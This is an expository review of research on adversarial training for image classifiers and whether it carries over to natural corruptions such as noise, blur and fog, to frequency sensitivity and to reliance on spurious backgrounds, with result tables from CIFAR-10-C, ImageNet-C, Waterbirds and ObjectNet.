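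One of the study's noise-based methods, which concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest loss, also shows that accuracy in noise is a limited check on defences. The method raised the share of images still classified correctly in the stronger noise from 47 to 68 per cent. It also seemed to resist attacks, with 33 per cent accuracy against PGD, but its accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack was zero.

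Work from 2026 suggests that the best amount of noise differs between adversarial attacks and natural changes to a picture. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) added noise to attacked pictures before passing them to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Weak noise barely helped, while stronger noise restored much of the accuracy under attack but gradually lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Under weak noise, CLIP's internal representation of attacked pictures changed slightly less than that of clean ones, so these adversarial examples were not in regions so small that any disturbance would move them out. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added noise to the networks themselves. Higher levels tended to work best against attacks and lower levels against natural changes, so choosing a level can mean favoring one kind of robustness over the other.

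### How far the argument extends

The case for a connection is strong for Gaussian noise. The error rate in noise and the distance from an input to the nearest error both measure the same error set, and in most tested networks one roughly predicts the other. This relationship does not explain why training leaves the decision boundary so close to the inputs. It could hold both for networks that rely on fragile features and for networks that store overlapping concepts.

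The argument also depends on noise spreading over thousands of directions, which most natural shifts don't do. Fog changes a picture in a few coordinated ways, mainly by making it paler and reducing its contrast. If fog changes every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.3, it moves the picture a distance of about 17. A misclassification there shows only that there is an error within 17 of the original, and gives no reason to expect one at 0.23. Noise and fog also differed in Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, where adversarial training and noise training both improved accuracy in noise but lowered it in fog.

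## Does training against attacks also protect against natural corruptions?

In 2019, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks published a comment connecting the study by Ilyas and colleagues to research on distribution shift. Many researchers in that field already believed that networks fail under a shift because they rely on superficial patterns, which predict the label in the training data but change easily elsewhere. Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are among these patterns. Fog or a cheap camera may corrupt such a feature by accident, while an attacker searches for the small change that corrupts it most. In their view, an adversarial example is therefore the worst case of a distribution shift and needs no special explanation. They concluded that researchers should test networks on many kinds of change, because an attacker can always find errors in a network that makes them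 under ordinary shifts.

Replying for the original study, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that tiny perturbations are a very small part of what networks should withstand. They said most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw in the models, such as a decision boundary too close to the data, and expected it to disappear in better models. Their own aim was to show that networks use patterns people cannot see, so finding more such patterns would strengthen their case.

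The view both sides share allows two opposite predictions about adversarial training. If attacks and corruptions destroy the same fragile patterns, a network that has learned to ignore those patterns should do better against both. If they destroy different patterns, a network that stops relying on one superficial pattern may come to rely on another, and do worse when a corruption destroys that one. Gilmer and Hendrycks thought adversarially trained networks had made this kind of swap, citing experiments that split images into frequencies.

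### Splitting a picture into frequencies

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns in which brightness rises and falls like a wave. Low-frequency patterns have broad stripes and form the general layout of light and colour. High-frequency patterns have stripes a few pixels wide and form edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern. In natural photographs, the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

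Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with most frequencies removed. Pictures with only low frequencies looked like blobs of colour, yet a network classified over 30 per cent of them correctly. When only high frequencies remained, the pictures looked almost uniformly grey, but accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent. The faint detail in photographs is therefore very informative, as Ilyas and colleagues had concluded from their relabelled pictures. But these networks had little else to learn from, so their accuracy doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses that detail.

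To find out which frequencies a finished network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to the test pictures:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

U is the pattern with frequency (i, j), scaled to length 1; v is the length of the change; and r is randomly +1 or −1. They plotted the error rate for every pattern on a map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10 they set v to 4, more than twice the length of the longest change that an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could make.

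The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust at middle and high frequencies, but less robust at the very lowest. Yin and colleagues confirmed this with random noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained network when the noise covered the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did far better when it covered the highest. Training on Gaussian noise had similar effects on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though Yin and colleagues did not map an adversarially trained network on ImageNet.

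Attacks on the two networks differ in the same way. PGD perturbations against the standard CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over all frequencies, while those against the adversarially trained one were mostly low-frequency. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) swapped frequencies between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images to find which parts of a perturbation cause errors. Most errors came from the attack's middle and high frequencies in standard networks, and from its low and middle frequencies in adversarially trained networks.

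### Results for each corruption

One can also calculate a corruption's frequencies from the difference between the corrupted picture and the original. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur mostly removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones. If the maps are a good guide, adversarial training should help with noise and blur but hurt performance in fog.

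The table gives Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities. One network had a filter that removed high frequencies from its input. Another used AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of ordinary edits, such as rotating and shearing, to the training pictures. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast edits because the test includes these.

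| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Adversarial training | Low frequencies only | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
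| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and lowered it on seven. It helped with every kind of noise, with pixelation and with JPEG compression. Among the blurs, it produced a large gain on glass blur and slight losses on defocus and motion blur.

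Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the measure. Average accuracy rose by nearly four points, but the mean corruption error, with the standard network as the baseline, worsened from 100 to 108. This measure averages the ratio of the two networks' errors on each corruption, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the standard network handles well. Errors in fog rose from 10.0 to 27.4 per cent, which raised the ratio for fog from 1 to 2.7. Errors on shot noise fell from 32.3 to 17.3 per cent, but this large gain lowered the ratio for shot noise only from 1 to 0.5.

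Many of the losses also have little to do with the corruptions themselves, because adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on clean pictures by nine points, and much of that loss carries over to corrupted ones. The adversarially trained network scored 87.1 per cent on brightened pictures, for example, almost the same as its 87.3 per cent on clean ones. It also lost less of its clean accuracy than the standard network did on snow, defocus blur, motion blur and elastic distortion. Fog, however, lowered the standard network's accuracy by about six points and the adversarially trained network's by nearly fifteen.

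### Fog or contrast?

The most quoted result in this debate is that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Gilmer and Hendrycks attribute this drop to fog, but Yin and colleagues attribute it to the most severe loss of contrast. The full results from Gilmer and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, confirm that Yin and colleagues are right.

| Severity | Contrast, standard (%) | Contrast, adversarial training (%) | Fog, standard (%) | Fog, adversarial training (%) |
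|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 91.7 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 44.2 |

The mistake does not weaken Gilmer and Hendrycks's argument, since the loss in the heaviest fog is 32 points rather than 30. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by only about eight points in mild fog, roughly as much as on clean pictures, and the loss grows steadily as the fog thickens.

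The average effect on contrast is less certain. The adversarially trained network averages 77.0 per cent in both papers, but the standard network averages 92.2 per cent in the results of Gilmer and colleagues and 82.3 per cent in those of Yin and colleagues. Adversarial training therefore lowers the average by about 15 points or about 5, depending on which standard network is the baseline. The two papers agree closely on fog.

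### Does frequency explain the pattern?

The gradient of the loss gives a simple reason why frequency might matter. If a corruption changes a picture x by a small amount d, the loss changes by roughly the product of d and the gradient g, which one can add up pattern by pattern:

$$L(x+d,y)-L(x,y)\approx\sum_k \hat g_k\,\hat d_k .$$

Here ĝₖ is the network's sensitivity to pattern k and d̂ₖ is how much the corruption changes that pattern. As an invented example, suppose there are only two patterns, one low-frequency and one high-frequency. A standard network has sensitivities of 1 and 3 to them, and adversarial training changes these to 1.5 and 0.5. Noise that changes the patterns by 0.2 and 1 raises the loss by 3.2 for the standard network and 0.8 for the adversarially trained one. Fog that changes them by 1 and 0.1 raises the loss by 1.3 for the standard network and 1.55 for the adversarially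 trained one. In this example, adversarial training helps against noise but hurts slightly in fog. The approximation is poor for changes as large as those caused by thick fog.

Yin and colleagues measured what share of each corruption's energy is in the high frequencies and compared how several networks performed. The larger this share, the more adversarial training tended to help. A network with a low-pass filter followed the same trend without adversarial training. It did better than the standard network on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. So a preference for low frequencies can produce most of the pattern without adversarial training.

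Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is not enough to protect a network from that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns but did worse on foggy images. Its accuracy fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent in the mildest fog and from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent in the heaviest. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs. Fog also changes the low frequencies in a coordinated way, for example by reducing contrast across the whole picture, which random noise does not imitate.

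Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that training networks against attacks restricted to low frequencies protected them from low-frequency attacks. They say that Yin and colleagues had claimed otherwise, but the two results are compatible. Yin and colleagues also reported better robustness to low-frequency patterns, though in their experiment this improvement did not transfer to fog.

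### Small pictures and large ones

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10's small images, and results differ for larger images. Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies of an attack most affect a network's output. Standard CIFAR-10 networks were mainly sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted their sensitivity towards low ones. Standard ImageNet networks were already sensitive mostly to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated that sensitivity further.

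They also removed frequencies from the training pictures at random. Removing 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, and 35 on ImageNet itself. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise found that a standard ImageNet vision transformer relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 network did. If an ImageNet network already relies less on the highest frequencies, adversarial training has less room to improve it.

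In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) directly test which frequencies networks are sensitive to, including on larger pictures. They define sensitivity to a frequency band as the band's share of the squared gradient, averaged over many pictures. Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low frequencies on a dataset of house numbers, and to a wide range on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets.

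Researchers can calculate this share during training, so they can also penalise it. Krishnamachari and colleagues penalised a network's sensitivity to middle and high frequencies during training, which gave it a preference for low frequencies without training it on attacks. The table compares this network with standard and adversarially trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes, with corruptions at the second of five severity levels.

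| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 84.6 | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| Defocus blur | 59.2 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Motion blur | 71.4 | 67.0 | 76.6 |
| JPEG compression | 74.1 | 79.0 | 75.5 |
| Snow | 46.8 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| Contrast | 40.9 | 18.5 | 46.6 |
| Fog | 44.6 | 13.7 | 46.7 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog even more here than on CIFAR-10, by more than two thirds in fairly light fog. It also reduced accuracy on all four types of blur, but the penalty improved accuracy on blur and did not reduce it in fog or at low contrast. A preference for low frequencies therefore cannot be the whole reason adversarially trained networks do badly in fog.

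This conflicts with the earlier result for the low-frequency filter, which reduced accuracy in fog. The difference may be that the filter deletes fine detail, while the penalty only makes the network less sensitive to it, so a network trained with the penalty can still use edges that survive the fog. The penalty may also make training on this small dataset work better, since a penalty that evened out sensitivity across frequencies raised accuracy to 59.7 per cent in fog and 88.5 per cent on clean pictures.

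Newer studies also find that changing a network's frequency preference brings limited gains. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) steered a ResNet-18 towards low frequencies without training it on attacks, which helped mainly with blur. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 68.3 to 68.6 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. *FastDINOv2* (2025) made a network that learns without labels rely more on high frequencies, by training it first on pictures with only low frequencies and later on complete ones. The network did better with fog, frost, brightness and contrast. Its overall accuracy on corrupted pictures was 46.6 per cent, close to the 46.8 per cent of an ordinary network that had trained for longer.

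Low frequencies are not safe to rely on either. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks in which texture should determine the class, and found that standard networks had learned low-frequency shortcuts. Even the mildest fog reduced accuracy by as much as 70 per cent, and removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy by up to 40 per cent. Broad patches of light and colour are robust to small perturbations but not to fog. These results fit Gilmer and Hendrycks's suspicion that a network can exchange one superficial pattern for another.

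### Smaller attacks in training

The experiments above mostly used networks that other researchers had adversarially trained to resist strong attacks, or the usual budgets for such training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) asked whether a different budget would protect better against corruptions. They trained ResNet-18s with a range of ℓ∞ budgets and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 74.5 per cent with standard training, 73.8 per cent with the usual budget of 8/255, and 82.7 per cent with a budget of only 1/255.

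The main reason seems to be clean accuracy. Training with a large budget lowers accuracy on all pictures, corrupted or not, whereas training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1 to 93.3 per cent. The network most resistant to attacks is therefore not the best for corrupted pictures, and a researcher who tests only the usual robust networks may wrongly conclude that adversarial training doesn't help against corruptions.

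An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 worked slightly better, with 83.4 per cent. It is surprising that such a small budget helps, because most corruptions move a picture at least ten times as far. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise moved a picture by 2.2 to 5.3, depending on severity, and fog by 2.8 to 10.2. They suggest that the small budget helps against these larger changes because of the link Gilmer and colleagues had found between random noise and the distance to the boundary.

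Training on random noise takes less computation than adversarial training, but it can leave a network worse at handling weaker noise. Noise with a fixed σ nearly always has about the same length, so a network trained only on such pictures gets almost no training on less noisy ones. Kireev and colleagues found that its loss was lowest close to the noise level used in training and higher for weaker noise. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it limits the loss everywhere within the perturbation budget. Leaving half of the training pictures free of noise also mostly solves it. With σ = 0.1, this raised accuracy on corrupted pictures to 85.0 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for the best network trained only on noisy pictures. These scores overstate how well noise training protects against corruptions in general, because the test includes Gaussian noise and similar corruptions.

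Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget improved average performance on all four groups of corruptions in the benchmark (noise, blur, weather and digital damage). Training only on noisy images made performance worse on the weather and digital groups. But in fog and at low contrast, every method in this comparison did worse than standard training. They also tried penalising the size of the loss gradient, which should have nearly the same effect as adversarial training when the budget is very small. This helped much less, so the gain from adversarial training must come partly from how the loss behaves further from the original image, where the gradient no longer predicts it well.

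On larger images the benefit almost disappeared. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5 per cent with standard training, 47.7 with adversarial training at the best ℓ∞ perturbation size, and 48.4 at the best ℓ2 size. The augmentation method AugMix reached 52.3 per cent. Kireev and colleagues raised this to 54.8 per cent by combining AugMix with a variant of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the image. Adversarial training can therefore improve results when added to ordinary augmentation, but it is a weak substitute for it.

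### Separate statistics for attacked pictures

Another way to avoid the loss of clean accuracy is to keep attacked and clean pictures partly apart during training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, call their version AdvProp. It changes batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales internal values using their mean and variance over a group of pictures. Attacked pictures produce different internal values from clean ones, so a mean taken over both fits neither. AdvProp keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for each kind of picture, and shares all the other weights:

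$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[L_{\text{main}}(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{aux}}(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The main layers process clean pictures and the auxiliary layers process attacked ones. After training, developers discard the auxiliary layers. The table shows results for EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet and two of the shifted test sets. The middle row gives results for a network trained on the same mixture of clean and attacked pictures but with a single set of normalisation layers.

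| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%, lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 59.4 | 37.7 |
| Clean and attacked pictures, shared statistics | 85.1 | 56.0 | 40.4 |
| AdvProp | 85.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

Roughly half of the improvement on corrupted pictures came from the attacked pictures, and the rest from the separate statistics. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most four levels out of 255, and the network was much larger than those in most earlier experiments. Xie and colleagues show that attack strength and network size both matter. Ordinary mixed training lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a limit of one level, and the largest with four or more.

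Kireev and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C and found less need for separate statistics. AdvProp scored 82.9 per cent, ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training with a well-chosen budget scored 82.7, and the ℓ2 version scored 83.4. AdvProp had higher clean accuracy, at 94.7 per cent. The two papers can both be right, because a perturbation as small as 1/255 hardly changes a network's internal statistics and so leaves the second set of layers little to correct.

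AdvProp is also weak evidence on whether a network that resists attacks copes better with corruptions, because Xie and colleagues wanted to improve recognition, not to defend against attacks. AdvProp discards the layers that adapted to attacked pictures before the network is used. The results do show that attacked pictures can be good training data, as rotated or recoloured pictures can. AutoAugment, which uses no attacks, produced larger gains on CIFAR-10-C than adversarial training did.

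### When the protection carries over

The size of a corruption is a poor guide to whether adversarial training will help. Kireev and colleagues found that the heaviest fog changes a picture by 10.2 and the strongest change in brightness by 13.0, yet fog does far more harm. It matters more whether a corruption changes the picture in the same directions as the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, those attacks mostly disturb fine detail, as do noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, and adversarial training helps with all three of these corruptions. It hurts in fog, which spares much of the fine detail but alters the broad patches of light and dark that an adversarially trained network relies on more heavily.

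The evidence therefore supports a shared cause for adversarial attacks and corruptions that scramble fine detail, at least on small images. For blur, the support is weaker than Yin and colleagues' summary suggests, because the gains depend on the type of blur and disappeared on the 25 ImageNet classes. The gains are most reliable for noise, and the half-space formula gives a reason to expect this whatever features the network uses.

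Adversarial training doesn't seem to help with shifts that don't resemble a perturbation. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and accuracy was 33.2 per cent with standard training and with adversarial training under either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet-A, adversarial training lowered accuracy slightly, from 5.9 per cent to 5.0 per cent with the ℓ∞ budget and 5.5 per cent with the ℓ2 budget.

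AdvProp's seven-point gain on ImageNet-A is an apparent exception, but much of it may come from better recognition in general rather than from resistance to attacks. Among the networks that Taori and colleagues compared, those better than ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each extra point of clean accuracy. At that rate, AdvProp's gain of 0.7 points on clean pictures would account for nearly six of the seven points. This estimate is rough, since the network with shared statistics gained almost as much on clean pictures but only 2.7 points on ImageNet-A.

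## Can training against attacks make models rely more on misleading context?

Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes networks worse at handling images that break the usual link between object and background, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach. Noise and fog don't break that link, because the cow is still in a field. Adversarial training favors cues that an attacker can't easily alter, so a network may learn to rely more on the grass to recognize the cow.

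### The loss under attack

Moayeri and colleagues first analyze this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of the features X. Y depends only on the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but give no further information about Y once the core features are known.

An attacker who shifts the features by δ changes the prediction by the weighted sum of the shifts. With a budget of ε in the ℓp norm, the largest possible change is ε‖θ‖_q, where θ is the list of weights and ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm. For an ℓ2 attack this is the ordinary length of θ, for an ℓ∞ attack the sum of the absolute weights, and for an ℓ1 attack (which limits the total change across features) the largest single weight. The attacker always pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so this amount adds to the absolute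 error. If all the variables are Gaussian, squaring and averaging gives

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2 .$$

Here σ_θ² is the model's ordinary mean squared error,

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2,$$

where θ^opt holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels. The constant c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36.

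Without an attacker (ε = 0), the loss is just σ_θ². The true weights minimise it, so the spurious features get no weight. With an attacker, large weights raise the loss, and the norm determines which sets of weights count as large.

### An example with two features

Suppose two features each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Only the first affects the label, so the true weights are (1, 0). The label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's budget is 1. The table compares a model that uses the true weights with one that splits its weight equally between the two features.

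| | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Loss under an ℓ2 attack | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Loss under an ℓ∞ attack | 1.17 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary squared error if the correlation vanishes | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Splitting the weight reduces accuracy only slightly while the two features agree. It lowers the ℓ2 norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, which helps against an ℓ2 attack, but the absolute weights still add up to 1, so it doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack. If the correlation vanishes at test time, half of the prediction comes from a feature unrelated to the label.

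Neither set of weights minimises the loss under attack. The weights that do are about (0.44, 0.31) for the ℓ2 attack and (0.47, 0) for the ℓ∞ attack. When the correlation vanishes, the squared error of the ℓ2 model rises from 0.11 to 0.42, while that of the ℓ∞ model stays at about 0.3.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between attack norms as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only the core feature, an ℓ2 attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on it, but if the model also uses a second feature, the attacker has to divide the budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so a second feature doesn't help the model in this way. An ℓ1 attacker does best by attacking only the feature with the largest weight, so the model's best defence is to make its weights equal. In their simulations with ℓ1 attacks, the spurious features' share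 of the squared weights levelled off at the fraction of features that were spurious.

The result for ℓ∞ depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If that feature is three times as large, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 did before. The absolute weights then add up to 0.67, and the loss under the ℓ∞ attack is 0.77, compared with 1.17 for the true weights. In this example, using the spurious feature lowers the loss under attack once its scale exceeds that of the core feature by about 11 per cent. Backgrounds in photographs plausibly meet this condition, since grass and sand differ by far more than eight colour levels.

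### The same preference without an attacker

Anything that penalises large weights can have a similar effect. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that ℓ2 adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, and that ℓ∞ adversarial training behaves much like the Lasso, which penalises absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. In the two-feature example, a ridge penalty of about 0.65 with no attacker gives the same weights as training against the ℓ2 attack, (0.44, 0.31).

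In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ridge regression with many features. They measured reliance on a spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, as if swapping the boat in a picture for a truck, and checking whether the prediction still varied with the original label. The expected reliance was zero without a ridge penalty, but adding one made the model use the spurious feature. The penalty that gave the lowest error on the training distribution lay in a range where increasing it also increased reliance. Tuning a model for ordinary accuracy can therefore increase its use of misleading context, even without training on attacks.

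Adversarial training may resemble the Lasso in neural networks too. *Inequality phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few features dominate the predictions of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Relying on a few features helps under distribution shift only if they are core features.

Oddly, preparing for the worst distribution shift produces the same preference. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, study an adversary who moves the whole test distribution, with a limit on the root-mean-square distance the inputs move. For linear regression, the worst-case loss is

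$$\big(\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2 ,$$

which is almost the same as the loss under an ℓ2 attack. In the example it is 1.21 for the true weights and 0.91 for the equal split. But the shift that removes the correlation is not the worst one for either model. The equal split has the better worst case but does much worse under that shift, with an error of 0.51 against 0.01 for the true weights.

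### New backgrounds for old objects

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks to see whether they behave like the linear model. The networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The researchers compared each with a standard network of the same architecture.

One of their tests uses ImageNet-9, a dataset from *Noise or Signal* (2020) that groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, who built it, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a picture of a random class. Both versions contain cut-and-paste artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the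 background gap, measures the effect of losing a helpful background.

Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger background gap than the standard network, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. The clearest case was the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Random backgrounds reduced its accuracy by 18.9 per cent relative to Mixed-Same, compared with 9.7 per cent for the standard ResNet-50.

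Some of this difference may come from the robust network's lower overall accuracy. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 56.1 per cent, against 75.8 per cent for the standard network, and Xiao and colleagues had found that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds. Among their standard networks, a small MobileNet with an ImageNet accuracy of 67.9 per cent scored 69.7 per cent on Mixed-Same and 56.1 per cent on Mixed-Rand. This relative drop of 19.5 per cent is slightly larger than the robust ResNet-50's, even though the MobileNet had no adversarial training. The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is rough.

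However, lower accuracy can't easily explain every case. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, to 67.4 per cent for the ResNet-18 and 74.1 per cent for the ResNet-50. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had larger gaps, so at least one of these two did.

The other test with pasted backgrounds is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on pictures of land or water. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard ResNet-50 classified 97.3 per cent of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent in the group where it did worst.

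Moayeri and colleagues kept the internal features of their ImageNet networks fixed, trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All of the ℓ2-trained networks and 60 per cent of the ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap than the standard network, and the gap mostly grew with the attack budget. The experiment tests which cues the ImageNet features make available, but it does not show how a whole network trained on Waterbirds under attack would behave.

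Results from Sagawa and colleagues suggest that weight penalties can increase reliance on the background in deep networks too. When they greatly increased the ℓ2 penalty on the weights during otherwise standard training, average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 95.7 per cent, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent. The stronger penalty stopped the network from fitting the few training pictures with unusual backgrounds. When they instead trained the network to minimise the loss of its worst group, the same strong penalty helped, and worst-group accuracy was 84.6 per cent. Whether a weight penalty increases reliance on the background therefore depends on the rest of the training objective.

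### Noise on the object or on the background

Pasted pictures look artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to the object or the background in ordinary photographs. If noise on the background lowers a network's accuracy more than noise on the object, the network presumably relies more on the background. Their measure compares the two drops and corrects for how well the network handles noise in general.

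The experiments used RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Networks trained with larger ℓ2 attack budgets were relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets. Larger ℓ∞ budgets had this effect on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M.

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that scale is the reason. With ten very different classes, an attacker would have to change a background a lot to make it look typical of another class. With 1,000 classes, some other class probably has a similar background, so a smaller change is enough. This would fit the linear theory, in which ℓ∞ training favours spurious features only when they are hard to move. They did not measure the scales, so this explanation remains a guess.

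### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests networks on real photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes. The workers followed randomly chosen instructions on the object's orientation, its location and the camera angle, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The test set has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113 classes, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

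Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C ratio was about the same for all the networks, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training hurts robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. The blur and noise in ImageNet-C leave an object on its usual background, so the correlation between the two remains.

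That conclusion is too strong. Their ImageNet-C results cover noise, blur and digital damage but leave out the weather group, which includes fog. Fog leaves the background in place, yet adversarial training reduces accuracy far more on foggy images than on clean ones.

Dividing by ImageNet accuracy is also a weak correction for ObjectNet. If every network lost 40 points on ObjectNet, one with an ImageNet accuracy of 75 per cent would keep 47 per cent of that accuracy, while one with 55 per cent would keep only 27 per cent. The less accurate network would have a lower ratio even if it relied on backgrounds no more than the other. It would be better to compare each network with standard networks that have the same ImageNet accuracy, as Taori and colleagues do in their measure of effective robustness.

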